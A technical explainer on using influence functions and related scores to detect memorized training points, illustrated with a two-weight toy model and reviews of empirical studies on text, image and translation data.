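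The influence formula describes only the minimum near the trained parameters. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) stresses that this does not prevent its use on a non-convex loss. Retraining may not end at that minimum, however, so *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) argues that influence can in general predict only the effect of a limited amount of further training on the changed loss.

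The isolated point behaves this way. If gradient descent starts from zero weights with $k = 0.01$, the second weight comes within 1% of its final value after about 4.6 units of training time, where training time is the step size times the number of steps. If the point is then removed and training continues, only the weak penalty acts on that weight, which takes about 460 units to lose 99% of its value. After one unit it has fallen by 0.0099, close to the influence estimate of 0.0098. Without the penalty, it would never fall. A near-zero influence can therefore accurately predict the effect of further training and still fail to detect memorization, because the memorization score compares networks trained from scratch.

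### Remedies and their costs

The next table gives several alternative scores for the two points, with $k = 0.01$ unless stated otherwise. The scores are in different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Score | Isolated point (memorized) | Mislabeled point (not memorized) |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the weights | 0.0098 | 0.0198 |
| The same after training with $k = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.0195 |
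| TracIn, from the start of training | 0.5 | 20 |
| Influence without the residual (leverage) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Influence divided by one minus leverage | 0.990 | 0.0200 |
| Actual change after retraining | 0.990 | 0.0200 |

A stronger penalty restores the right order but changes the model. At $k = 1$, the output at the isolated point is 0.5 instead of 0.99, so the estimate describes a model that fits the point only halfway. Heavier damping changes only the calculation. In the two-weight model, it makes the problem worse by further shrinking the estimate in the isolated direction. In networks, Bae and colleagues found that more damping makes the calculation more accurate for a response that stays close to the trained parameters, but moves it further from the result of retraining.

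Influence doesn't shrink this way in earlier copies of the network, because the residual was still large then. TracIn (Pruthi et al.) sums gradient products over copies saved during training. For the isolated point, the sum is about 0.5, which is also how much the point's loss would rise if it were left out of training. The figures in the table assume many small steps and five units of training time. The mislabeled point scores about 20 because the model never fits it, so its residual stays near 2. Its score would keep growing as long as training continued.

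Using a single early copy of the model requires choosing the right point in training. Zhang and Zhang flipped 40% of the training labels and tracked which training images had the most influence on test images as the model trained. Correctly labeled images dominated at first. The share of wrongly labeled images then rose, and fell again once the model had learned the wrong labels.

$J$, which leaves out the residual, takes about as much computation as influence. For the network trained on a million particle collisions, computing one prediction's sensitivity to every training label took under 0.2 seconds, after less than five minutes of setup. The accuracy of $J$ depends on how the curvature is calculated, so replacing the exact Hessian with the Gauss-Newton version on MNIST lowered the $R^2$ of $J$ from 0.92 to 0.74.

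Without the residual, though, the score doesn't depend on whether a point's label is surprising. Suppose the isolated point were at (1, 1) instead of (0, 1), like a tabby with one odd detail. Its leverage would still be 0.99. But a model trained without it would output 0.98 for it and label it correctly, so its memorization score would be 0.

Dividing the influence by one minus the leverage undoes the shrinkage while keeping the residual. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) extends this correction beyond linear regression by computing each point's influence with a Hessian that excludes that point's own curvature. For logistic regression, this amounts to the same division, with leverage $h_i = p_i(1 - p_i)\, x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss and $p_i$ is the predicted probability. This adds one matrix-vector product per point.

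The tests covered image, text and audio data, using logistic regression on fixed features and removing 0.1% to 5% of the training set. Plain influence typically underestimated the effects of removal, and the corrected version came close to the results of refitting. On a set of dog and fish photos with more features than photos, plain influence became accurate only under a strong penalty.

In another test, they added a mislabeled photo to a set of truck and car photos and estimated the effect of removing it. Plain influence tended to underestimate the effect on the model's prediction for that photo, and the corrected version was much closer.

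The correction also explains why plain influence sometimes ranks points well despite being too small. If all points have similar leverage, dividing by $1 - h_i$ hardly changes their order. A training set that mixes isolated and clustered points has very unequal leverages, so the order can change, as it does in the two-weight model. On a set of cat and dog photos, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that plain influence ranked the removed groups in the wrong order.

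For a point that the model fits almost perfectly, the correction divides one tiny number by another, so small errors in either can change the result substantially. Adding damping as large as the penalty halves the corrected estimate for the isolated point, from 0.990 to 0.495. Influence calculations for large networks need both damping and an approximate Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins did not test networks, so it's unclear how well the correction works when the memorization happens in earlier layers.

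Another option is to replace the network with a model for which leaving a point out is easy. *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* (Ye, Borovykh and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process, a probabilistic form of kernel regression whose predictions have an exact formula. The kernel describes an infinitely wide version of the network with random parameters. The paper computes the average prediction at a training point with and without that point in the data, and the difference is close to the memorization score.

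The Gaussian process's estimates correlated better than those of influence functions or TracIn with the results of retraining the network without each chosen point. The calculation took 40 minutes on a graphics processor, while the retraining took 100 hours. Zhang and Zhang have a similar formula based on a different kernel. For the 40 most influential training points on a test image, its estimates correlated with retraining at 0.97 or higher, but their networks had a single hidden layer of at least 10,000 units.

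Both methods are limited because their kernel comes from the network's design, not from what the network has learned. They can count a photo as isolated in that fixed representation even if the trained network has moved it next to others of its class. The kernel also needs one entry for every pair of training points, which is 2.5 billion entries for the 50,000 photos of CIFAR-10.

Retraining from scratch is the only method here that measures the memorization score directly, and it takes thousands of runs. Continuing from a finished network is much faster, but it can leave a memorized point's effect in place, as happened with the isolated point. Even full retraining can be noisy for a single point. Basu and colleagues report that on ImageNet the measured effects of leaving out one photo were unreliable.

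### Removing a whole cluster

A small cluster causes another failure, because the remaining points mask the effect of removing any one of them. Suppose several identical points lie at (0, 1), like near-copies of the hairless cat photo. For $k = 0.01$, the table shows the change in the second weight after removing all of them, and two estimates that sum the points' individual effects.

| Points at (0, 1) | Leverage of each | Sum of influences | Sum of corrected influences | Retrained without all of them |
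|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.0099 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.999 |

The correction gives the exact answer for a single point. For two copies, its estimate of the effect of removing both is too small by a factor of 100. It is exact for removing either copy alone, but the remaining copy then supports the weight, so adding the two effects doesn't give the effect of removing both. The estimate is even worse for ten points. Each of them looks like an ordinary clustered point, although the model's output at (0, 1) depends entirely on the group.

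Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that adding up corrected influences works when the gradients and curvatures of different training points are almost unrelated, as they tend to be for random data with many features. Similar points violate this condition.

The effect of removing a group of points is usually estimated by adding up their plain influences. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), these sums correlated strongly with the actual effects across a range of data sets and group types but were consistently too small. When points are added, influence overestimates the effect instead. If the two-weight model starts without the isolated point, influence predicts that adding it will raise the second weight by 100, but the true rise is 0.99.

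A Newton step, which uses the Hessian computed without the whole group, was much more accurate in the 2019 experiments and is exact for the clusters in the table. However, it requires a new inverse for every group. The effects also no longer add up across points, so a researcher can't find the most influential group by picking the points with the highest scores.

Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, propose an approximation that takes less computation. They split the group in two by clustering its members' gradients and calculate the usual influence estimate for each part. Then they choose how far to move along each part's direction, this time accounting for the curvature of the removed losses. For the identical points in the table, this also gives the exact change.

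With a random 30% of the dog and fish photos removed, estimates that rescaled the group as a whole had a median $R^2$ of 0.891, and two-part estimates had a median $R^2$ of 0.945. For an image network on CIFAR-10 with a random 1% removed, the figures were 0.965 and 0.975.

These scores measure agreement with the proximal Bregman response, not with retraining. The groups were also chosen at random, and a random group seldom contains a whole small cluster. Removing a random 1% of the training set removes both photos of a given pair only about once in 10,000 draws. To test whether a network has memorized a small cluster, a researcher first has to know which points belong to it.

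## What influence scores find in real data sets

Anyone can work out which point the two-weight model memorizes. Doing the same for a real data set takes thousands of training runs, so researchers usually check influence rankings indirectly. They read the top-ranked points, remove them and retrain, or deliberately add errors to the data and see where those errors rank.

### Mixed reviews at the top of the ranking

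*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* used influence functions as a substitute for the memorization score on three language tasks. SST-2 contains 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. The SNLI task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, and the Yahoo Answers task is to sort questions and answers into ten topics. The researchers drew 10,000 training examples from each of these two datasets. They fine-tuned only the last two layers and the output layer of DistilBERT, a model pretrained on general text.

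Their score estimates how fast the probability of a point's own label would fall if the point lost a little weight. If $p$ is that probability and $g$ the gradient of the loss at the point, the score equals

$$p\; g^\top H^{-1} g,$$

which is the usual self-influence multiplied by $p$. In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to $1-p$, so with everything else fixed the score is proportional to $p(1-p)^2$. This is largest at $p = 1/3$ and close to zero at both ends. A label that the model never learns therefore gets a low score, as it does under Feldman's definition. But so does a label that the model has fitted almost perfectly, since the score at $p = 0.99$ is about 1,500 times lower than at $p = 1/3$.

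SST-2 also has sentiment labels for the phrases within each sentence, which allowed the researchers to check whether the top-ranked sentences are atypical.

| Training sentences | Positive phrases in negative reviews | Positive phrases in positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by score | 35.8% | 74.0% |
| All | 23.2% | 86.4% |
| Bottom 10% by score | 14.9% | 94.5% |

The sentences at the top tend to mix praise with criticism, while those at the bottom state a plain opinion, such as "A mess". In SNLI, some of the top examples depend on rare word pairs. One requires the model to treat a keyboard as a piano, a pair that occurs only twice in the training data.

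The researchers also divided each score among the words of the sentence. In the highest-scoring negative reviews, words of praise, which point toward the wrong label, received the largest shares. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the pixels around the belly of a frog-like cat contributed most to its score.

The rare word pairs fit the idea of an isolated point, but the mixed reviews fit it less well. Film reviews that contain both praise and criticism are hard to classify but common, so a high score may reflect the model's uncertainty more than a lack of similar examples. Counting phrases cannot distinguish between these explanations.

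### Removing the top or the bottom

The same researchers removed the top-ranked points, retrained five times and compared the result with removing equally many random points. On SST-2, removing the top 30% lowered test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. That is about 26 extra errors compared with 13 on the 1,821 test sentences. Removing the top-ranked points also lowered accuracy more than removing random ones on the other two language tasks and on a sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photos.

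They took the CIFAR-10 result as a sign that their score works like the subset estimator, because Feldman and Zhang had found the same pattern. This is weak support, since any ranking that puts useful points at the top would produce that pattern, whether or not the model memorizes those points.

Schioppa and colleagues ranked the ImageNet training photos by self-influence, removed the same share from either the top or the bottom of the ranking, and retrained a ResNet50. Removing photos with low self-influence reduced accuracy more than removing photos with high self-influence. They concluded that generalization contributes more to accuracy than memorization does in this setting.

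| | Language study | ImageNet study |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Top against random | Top against bottom |
| Training set | 6,920 to 10,000 examples | More than a million photos |
| Model | Pretrained, mostly frozen | ResNet50 trained on the photos |
| Score | Change in the label's probability | Change in the loss |

The two results can both be true. Both studies would have found what they did if removing 30% of the data led to a drop of 0.7 points when the examples were chosen at random, 1.4 when they came from the top of the ranking, and 2 when they came from the bottom. Random removal thins out every kind of example, while removing one end of a ranking can delete a whole kind. A low self-influence means that removing that one example does little harm, because similar examples support the same predictions, but removing all the low-scoring examples together may do more.

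Pretraining could also explain part of the difference. DistilBERT had already learned a good deal about language, and the CIFAR-10 classifier used features that another network had learned. Such models can probably lose many typical training examples with little effect on their performance. The ResNet50, however, had to learn from the ImageNet photos what ordinary objects look like.

The scores favor different points. Self-influence on the loss is high for points that the model fails to fit, while the factor $p$ in the language study ranks such points lower. Schioppa and colleagues found mislabeled images and cluttered scenes in the top-scoring tenth of ImageNet photos. Removing photos that a network never fitted or that have wrong labels does it little harm. Schioppa and colleagues' method also keeps only the directions of largest curvature, so it can miss photos that the network memorized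 in flat directions.

An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the language study. In *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021) used an estimate of self-influence that takes little compute to pick an easy and a difficult subset of equal size. A network trained only on the difficult photos also became much better at the easy ones, while a network trained only on the easy photos hardly improved on the difficult ones. However, they tested each network on the other subset, not on new photos. Settling the question would require removing the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring and a random share of points from the same data set, with the same model and both scores.

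Data quality matters too, as a test on machine translation shows. Schioppa and colleagues trained a model on clean German–English text and used it to score 100 million sentence pairs from the web, many of which were not translations at all. They then trained new models on the pairs with the lowest scores. A higher BLEU score means that a translation more closely matches a human one.

| Training data | BLEU |
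|---|---|
| All pairs | 17.8 |
| 14% chosen by simple rules | 22.6 |
| Lowest-scoring 10% | 30.8 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 30.3 |
| Lowest-scoring 1% | 19.6 |

Discarding the top 90% of the ranking greatly improved the model because so much of it was noise. The lowest 1% were mostly very short phrases, which are clean but teach the model little. The scoring model had not trained on these pairs, so the scores estimate how much each pair would change the model if it were added, which is not strictly self-influence. For the same reason, memorization could not have lowered the scores.

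### Planted errors and long training

When researchers plant wrong labels, they know in advance which points are mislabeled. Schioppa and colleagues took a tenth of MNIST, randomly relabeled 20% of the training digits and trained a network with 800,000 parameters. The table shows the chance, in percent, that a mislabeled digit has a higher self-influence than a correctly labeled one, where 50 is no better than random.

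| Score | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 100 epochs with a penalty on large parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 98.9 | 76.6 | 96.6 |
| TracIn, final network only | 98.7 | 63.1 | 99.3 |
| TracIn, ten saved networks | 99.7 | 92.3 | 99.7 |

These results match what happens in the two-weight model. After 100 epochs without a penalty, the network had overfitted, the wrong labels produced small gradients, and influence no longer identified them well. TracIn did better when it included networks saved earlier in training.

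The near-perfect scores after 10 epochs are also less useful for finding memorized points than they seem. The network labeled 94.8% of new digits correctly at that stage, so it had probably not yet memorized most of the wrong labels, even though the influence function gave them high scores. The influence function did much worse once the network had memorized them. A score that is good at finding label errors can therefore be bad at finding memorized labels.

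Influence scores also worked less well when computed from only part of the network. In a translation task, Schioppa and colleagues shuffled the English side of 256 out of 4,096 sentence pairs. Scores computed from all layers ranked a shuffled pair above an intact one 93.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for scores computed from only the last three decoder layers.

### A letter in the corner of one image

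A network can also memorize a detail of an image, such as a patient's name left on an X-ray. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks*, tested whether self-influence predicts such memorization. They put a letter A, five pixels wide, in the corner of a single training image and trained a network on the whole set. Then they showed the network images from a different data set, some with the letter and some with a random patch in the same place. They counted the letter as memorized if it changed the predictions more than random patches did.

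They repeated this for 30 MNIST images, the 15 with the highest TracIn self-influence and the 15 with the lowest, training a new network each time. The correlation between self-influence and memorization of the letter was 0.43. With only 30 images, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.7. Choosing images from the two extremes also tends to raise the correlation above what a random selection would give.

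On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, Hartley and Tsaftaris found no strong correlation. Networks often memorized the letter on images with low self-influence. They suspect that the letter was an easy shortcut on these harder data sets, so the network used it even when it could have learned the image from similar ones. Memorizing a letter is different from memorizing a label, so the result doesn't refute self-influence as a measure of label memorization. But it shows that a network can memorize something specific to an image even when the image's self-influence is low.

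### Minority groups in Waterbirds

In Waterbirds, the unusual points are the birds on the less common background for their type, so they are known in advance. Bayat and colleagues used TRAK to measure self-influence for the 4,795 training photos and found higher scores for these minority groups. Their own training method, which uses predictions for each photo from a network that had not trained on it, made the scores low and similar across groups. An older method that focuses on the group with the highest loss lowered the scores less, and mainly for the minority groups.

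The scores thus separate the groups on average, but nobody checked the scores of single photos against retraining. They may also reflect the background more than the bird. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, computed a common difficulty score, based on the size of the prediction error, for Waterbirds photos with and without their backgrounds. Removing the backgrounds changed the scores considerably. An ordinary bird can receive a higher score than an unusual one because of its background.

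### Cheaper scores

Liu and colleagues estimate self-influence from a single training run using turn-over dropout. Each training point gets its own fixed, random set of units that are switched off whenever the network trains on that point, so those units learn only from other points. The difference in loss between those units and the rest of the network estimates the effect of leaving the point out. When they gave 20,000 MNIST digits random labels, those digits scored much higher than the rest. The scores do not depend on the size of the final gradient, so they need not shrink when the network fits a point. But they apply to a network trained with some of its units switched off, which may memorize different points from one trained normally.

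Another score measures the curvature of the loss using second derivatives with respect to the input pixels, whereas the Hessian in an influence function contains second derivatives with respect to the parameters. The score is high if small changes to a photo sharply change the slope of the loss. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) cites earlier work in which the high-curvature photos looked rare, mislabeled or ambiguous. In the two-weight model, however, this curvature is $w_1^2 + w_2^2 \approx 1.94$ for all 101 points, so the score cannot distinguish them. It can be informative only if the model is nonlinear.

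Input curvature also has mixed results in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained such models on faces and ImageNet photos. The average curvature around training images rose as the models began to reproduce them, and it separated from the average around unseen images at about the time copying increased sharply. The score was less reliable for individual images. When copying began, the copied images had higher curvature than the others, but once the model was reproducing every training image, curvature did not predict which ones it copied most often. These results concern copying whole images, so they are only indirect evidence about memorizing labels.

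Loss averaged over training takes the least extra compute of these scores, since training computes the loss anyway. A memorized point usually starts with a high loss that falls late, so its average loss is high even when its final loss is zero. In the two-weight model, over five units of training time, the average loss is 0.0007 for an ordinary point, 0.05 for the isolated one and 1.96 for the mislabeled one. The score separates the isolated point from the cluster, but it ranks the mislabeled point, which the model never memorizes, far above both.

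Fazla and Hashemi note that others have proved a bound on the memorization score in terms of this accumulated loss, but they argue that this loss mostly reflects whichever feature the network learns first. For a simplified network, they prove that if the background is easy enough to learn, then early in training every bird on its usual background has an expected loss below $\log 2$ and every other bird has one above it, however typical the bird itself is. They instead train one network that favors the easy feature and a second that learns what remains, and average each network's loss separately. An ordinary network trained on a tenth of the Waterbirds photos, chosen by these two scores, did better on its worst group than one trained on all of them.

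### Raising a score on purpose

Some companies buy and sell training data, and a buyer might pay more for points with high memorization scores. Do and colleagues studied how a seller could exploit this by altering data to raise its scores. Their most effective method treats an image as a matrix of numbers and replaces it with its pseudoinverse (a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix), rescaled to valid pixel values. The seller keeps the original label and does not need to know the model or the scoring method.

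They tested this with the subset estimator, using 100 networks per experiment. With VGG-11, an image network, unaltered CIFAR-10 photos had an average memorization score of 0.23. Altering 10 photos raised their average score by 0.43, altering 100 raised it by 0.23, and altering 1,000 raised it by only 0.09. The increase may shrink because the altered photos become each other's neighbors. The method also raised the input curvature and the scores based on confidence during training, in most cases by more than the other alterations they tried.

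The estimator's high scores for these photos were correct, because the networks did memorize them. But a high score is not a sign of value. Test accuracy did not fall significantly, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would not notice.

### Choosing and checking a cut-off

The threshold $D$ in Kounavis and colleagues' definition has no natural value, so a researcher has to choose one by testing. The first step is to sort all the points by score. A clear gap between scores would suggest a threshold, but if the scores form a smooth curve, any threshold will separate points with nearly equal scores.

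The next step is to retrain without a sample of points from each side of the proposed cut-off. If the cut-off marks the top 10,000 of 50,000 training photos as memorized, the researcher could draw 100 photos at random from each side and train 100 networks, each without a random half of these 200 photos. Each sampled photo is left out of about half of the networks, which gives its estimated memorization score a standard error of at most 0.1. Each network still trains on 99.8% of the data, so the estimate is closer to the effect of leaving out a single photo than an estimate based on 70% subsets. At Feldman and Zhang's speed of four hours per run, the 100 runs would take about 17 days on one processor.

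Suppose that 80 of the 100 photos above the cut-off turn out to be memorized, and 10 of the 100 below it. The cut-off then finds about 8,000 memorized photos. It misses about 4,000, give or take 1,200 for sampling error, because 40,000 photos fall below it. If the researcher tries several cut-offs on these photos and keeps the best one, it will look more accurate than it is. It is safer to choose the cut-off with half of the sample and measure its errors on the other half.

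If the final network's loss is near zero on most of the missed photos, their scores have probably shrunk, and changing the cut-off will not fix that. The researcher should then switch to a score that includes earlier stages of training, or to the influence corrected for leverage.

The ranking also has to be stable across training runs. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* compared three runs on SST-2 with different random seeds and found rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Even at 0.98, if the scores follow a bell curve, about 13% of the points in the top tenth of one run will fall outside the top tenth of the next. The runs all started from the same pretrained model and changed only a few layers, so rankings from networks trained from scratch may agree less.

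Planted points test whether an influence score can detect memorization at all. A researcher can give wrong labels to 500 random photos, train the network, and keep only the planted points whose wrong labels it has fitted, since it has not memorized the others. The test also needs rare photos with correct labels, because they can behave differently. The researcher can create these by picking a few small groups of similar photos and removing all but one from each. Planting pairs of identical photos with the same wrong label shows whether the score misses points that support each other. Each kind of planted point needs its own detection rate, because good results on the mislabeled random photos can hide failures on the others.

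The researcher should report what share of points switches between memorized and generalizable when the seed, the damping constant or the length of training changes. If 13% of the points marked as memorized lose that label with a new seed, a list of individual points is unreliable, although averages over the whole group may still hold. Points that switch often are better reported as undecided.
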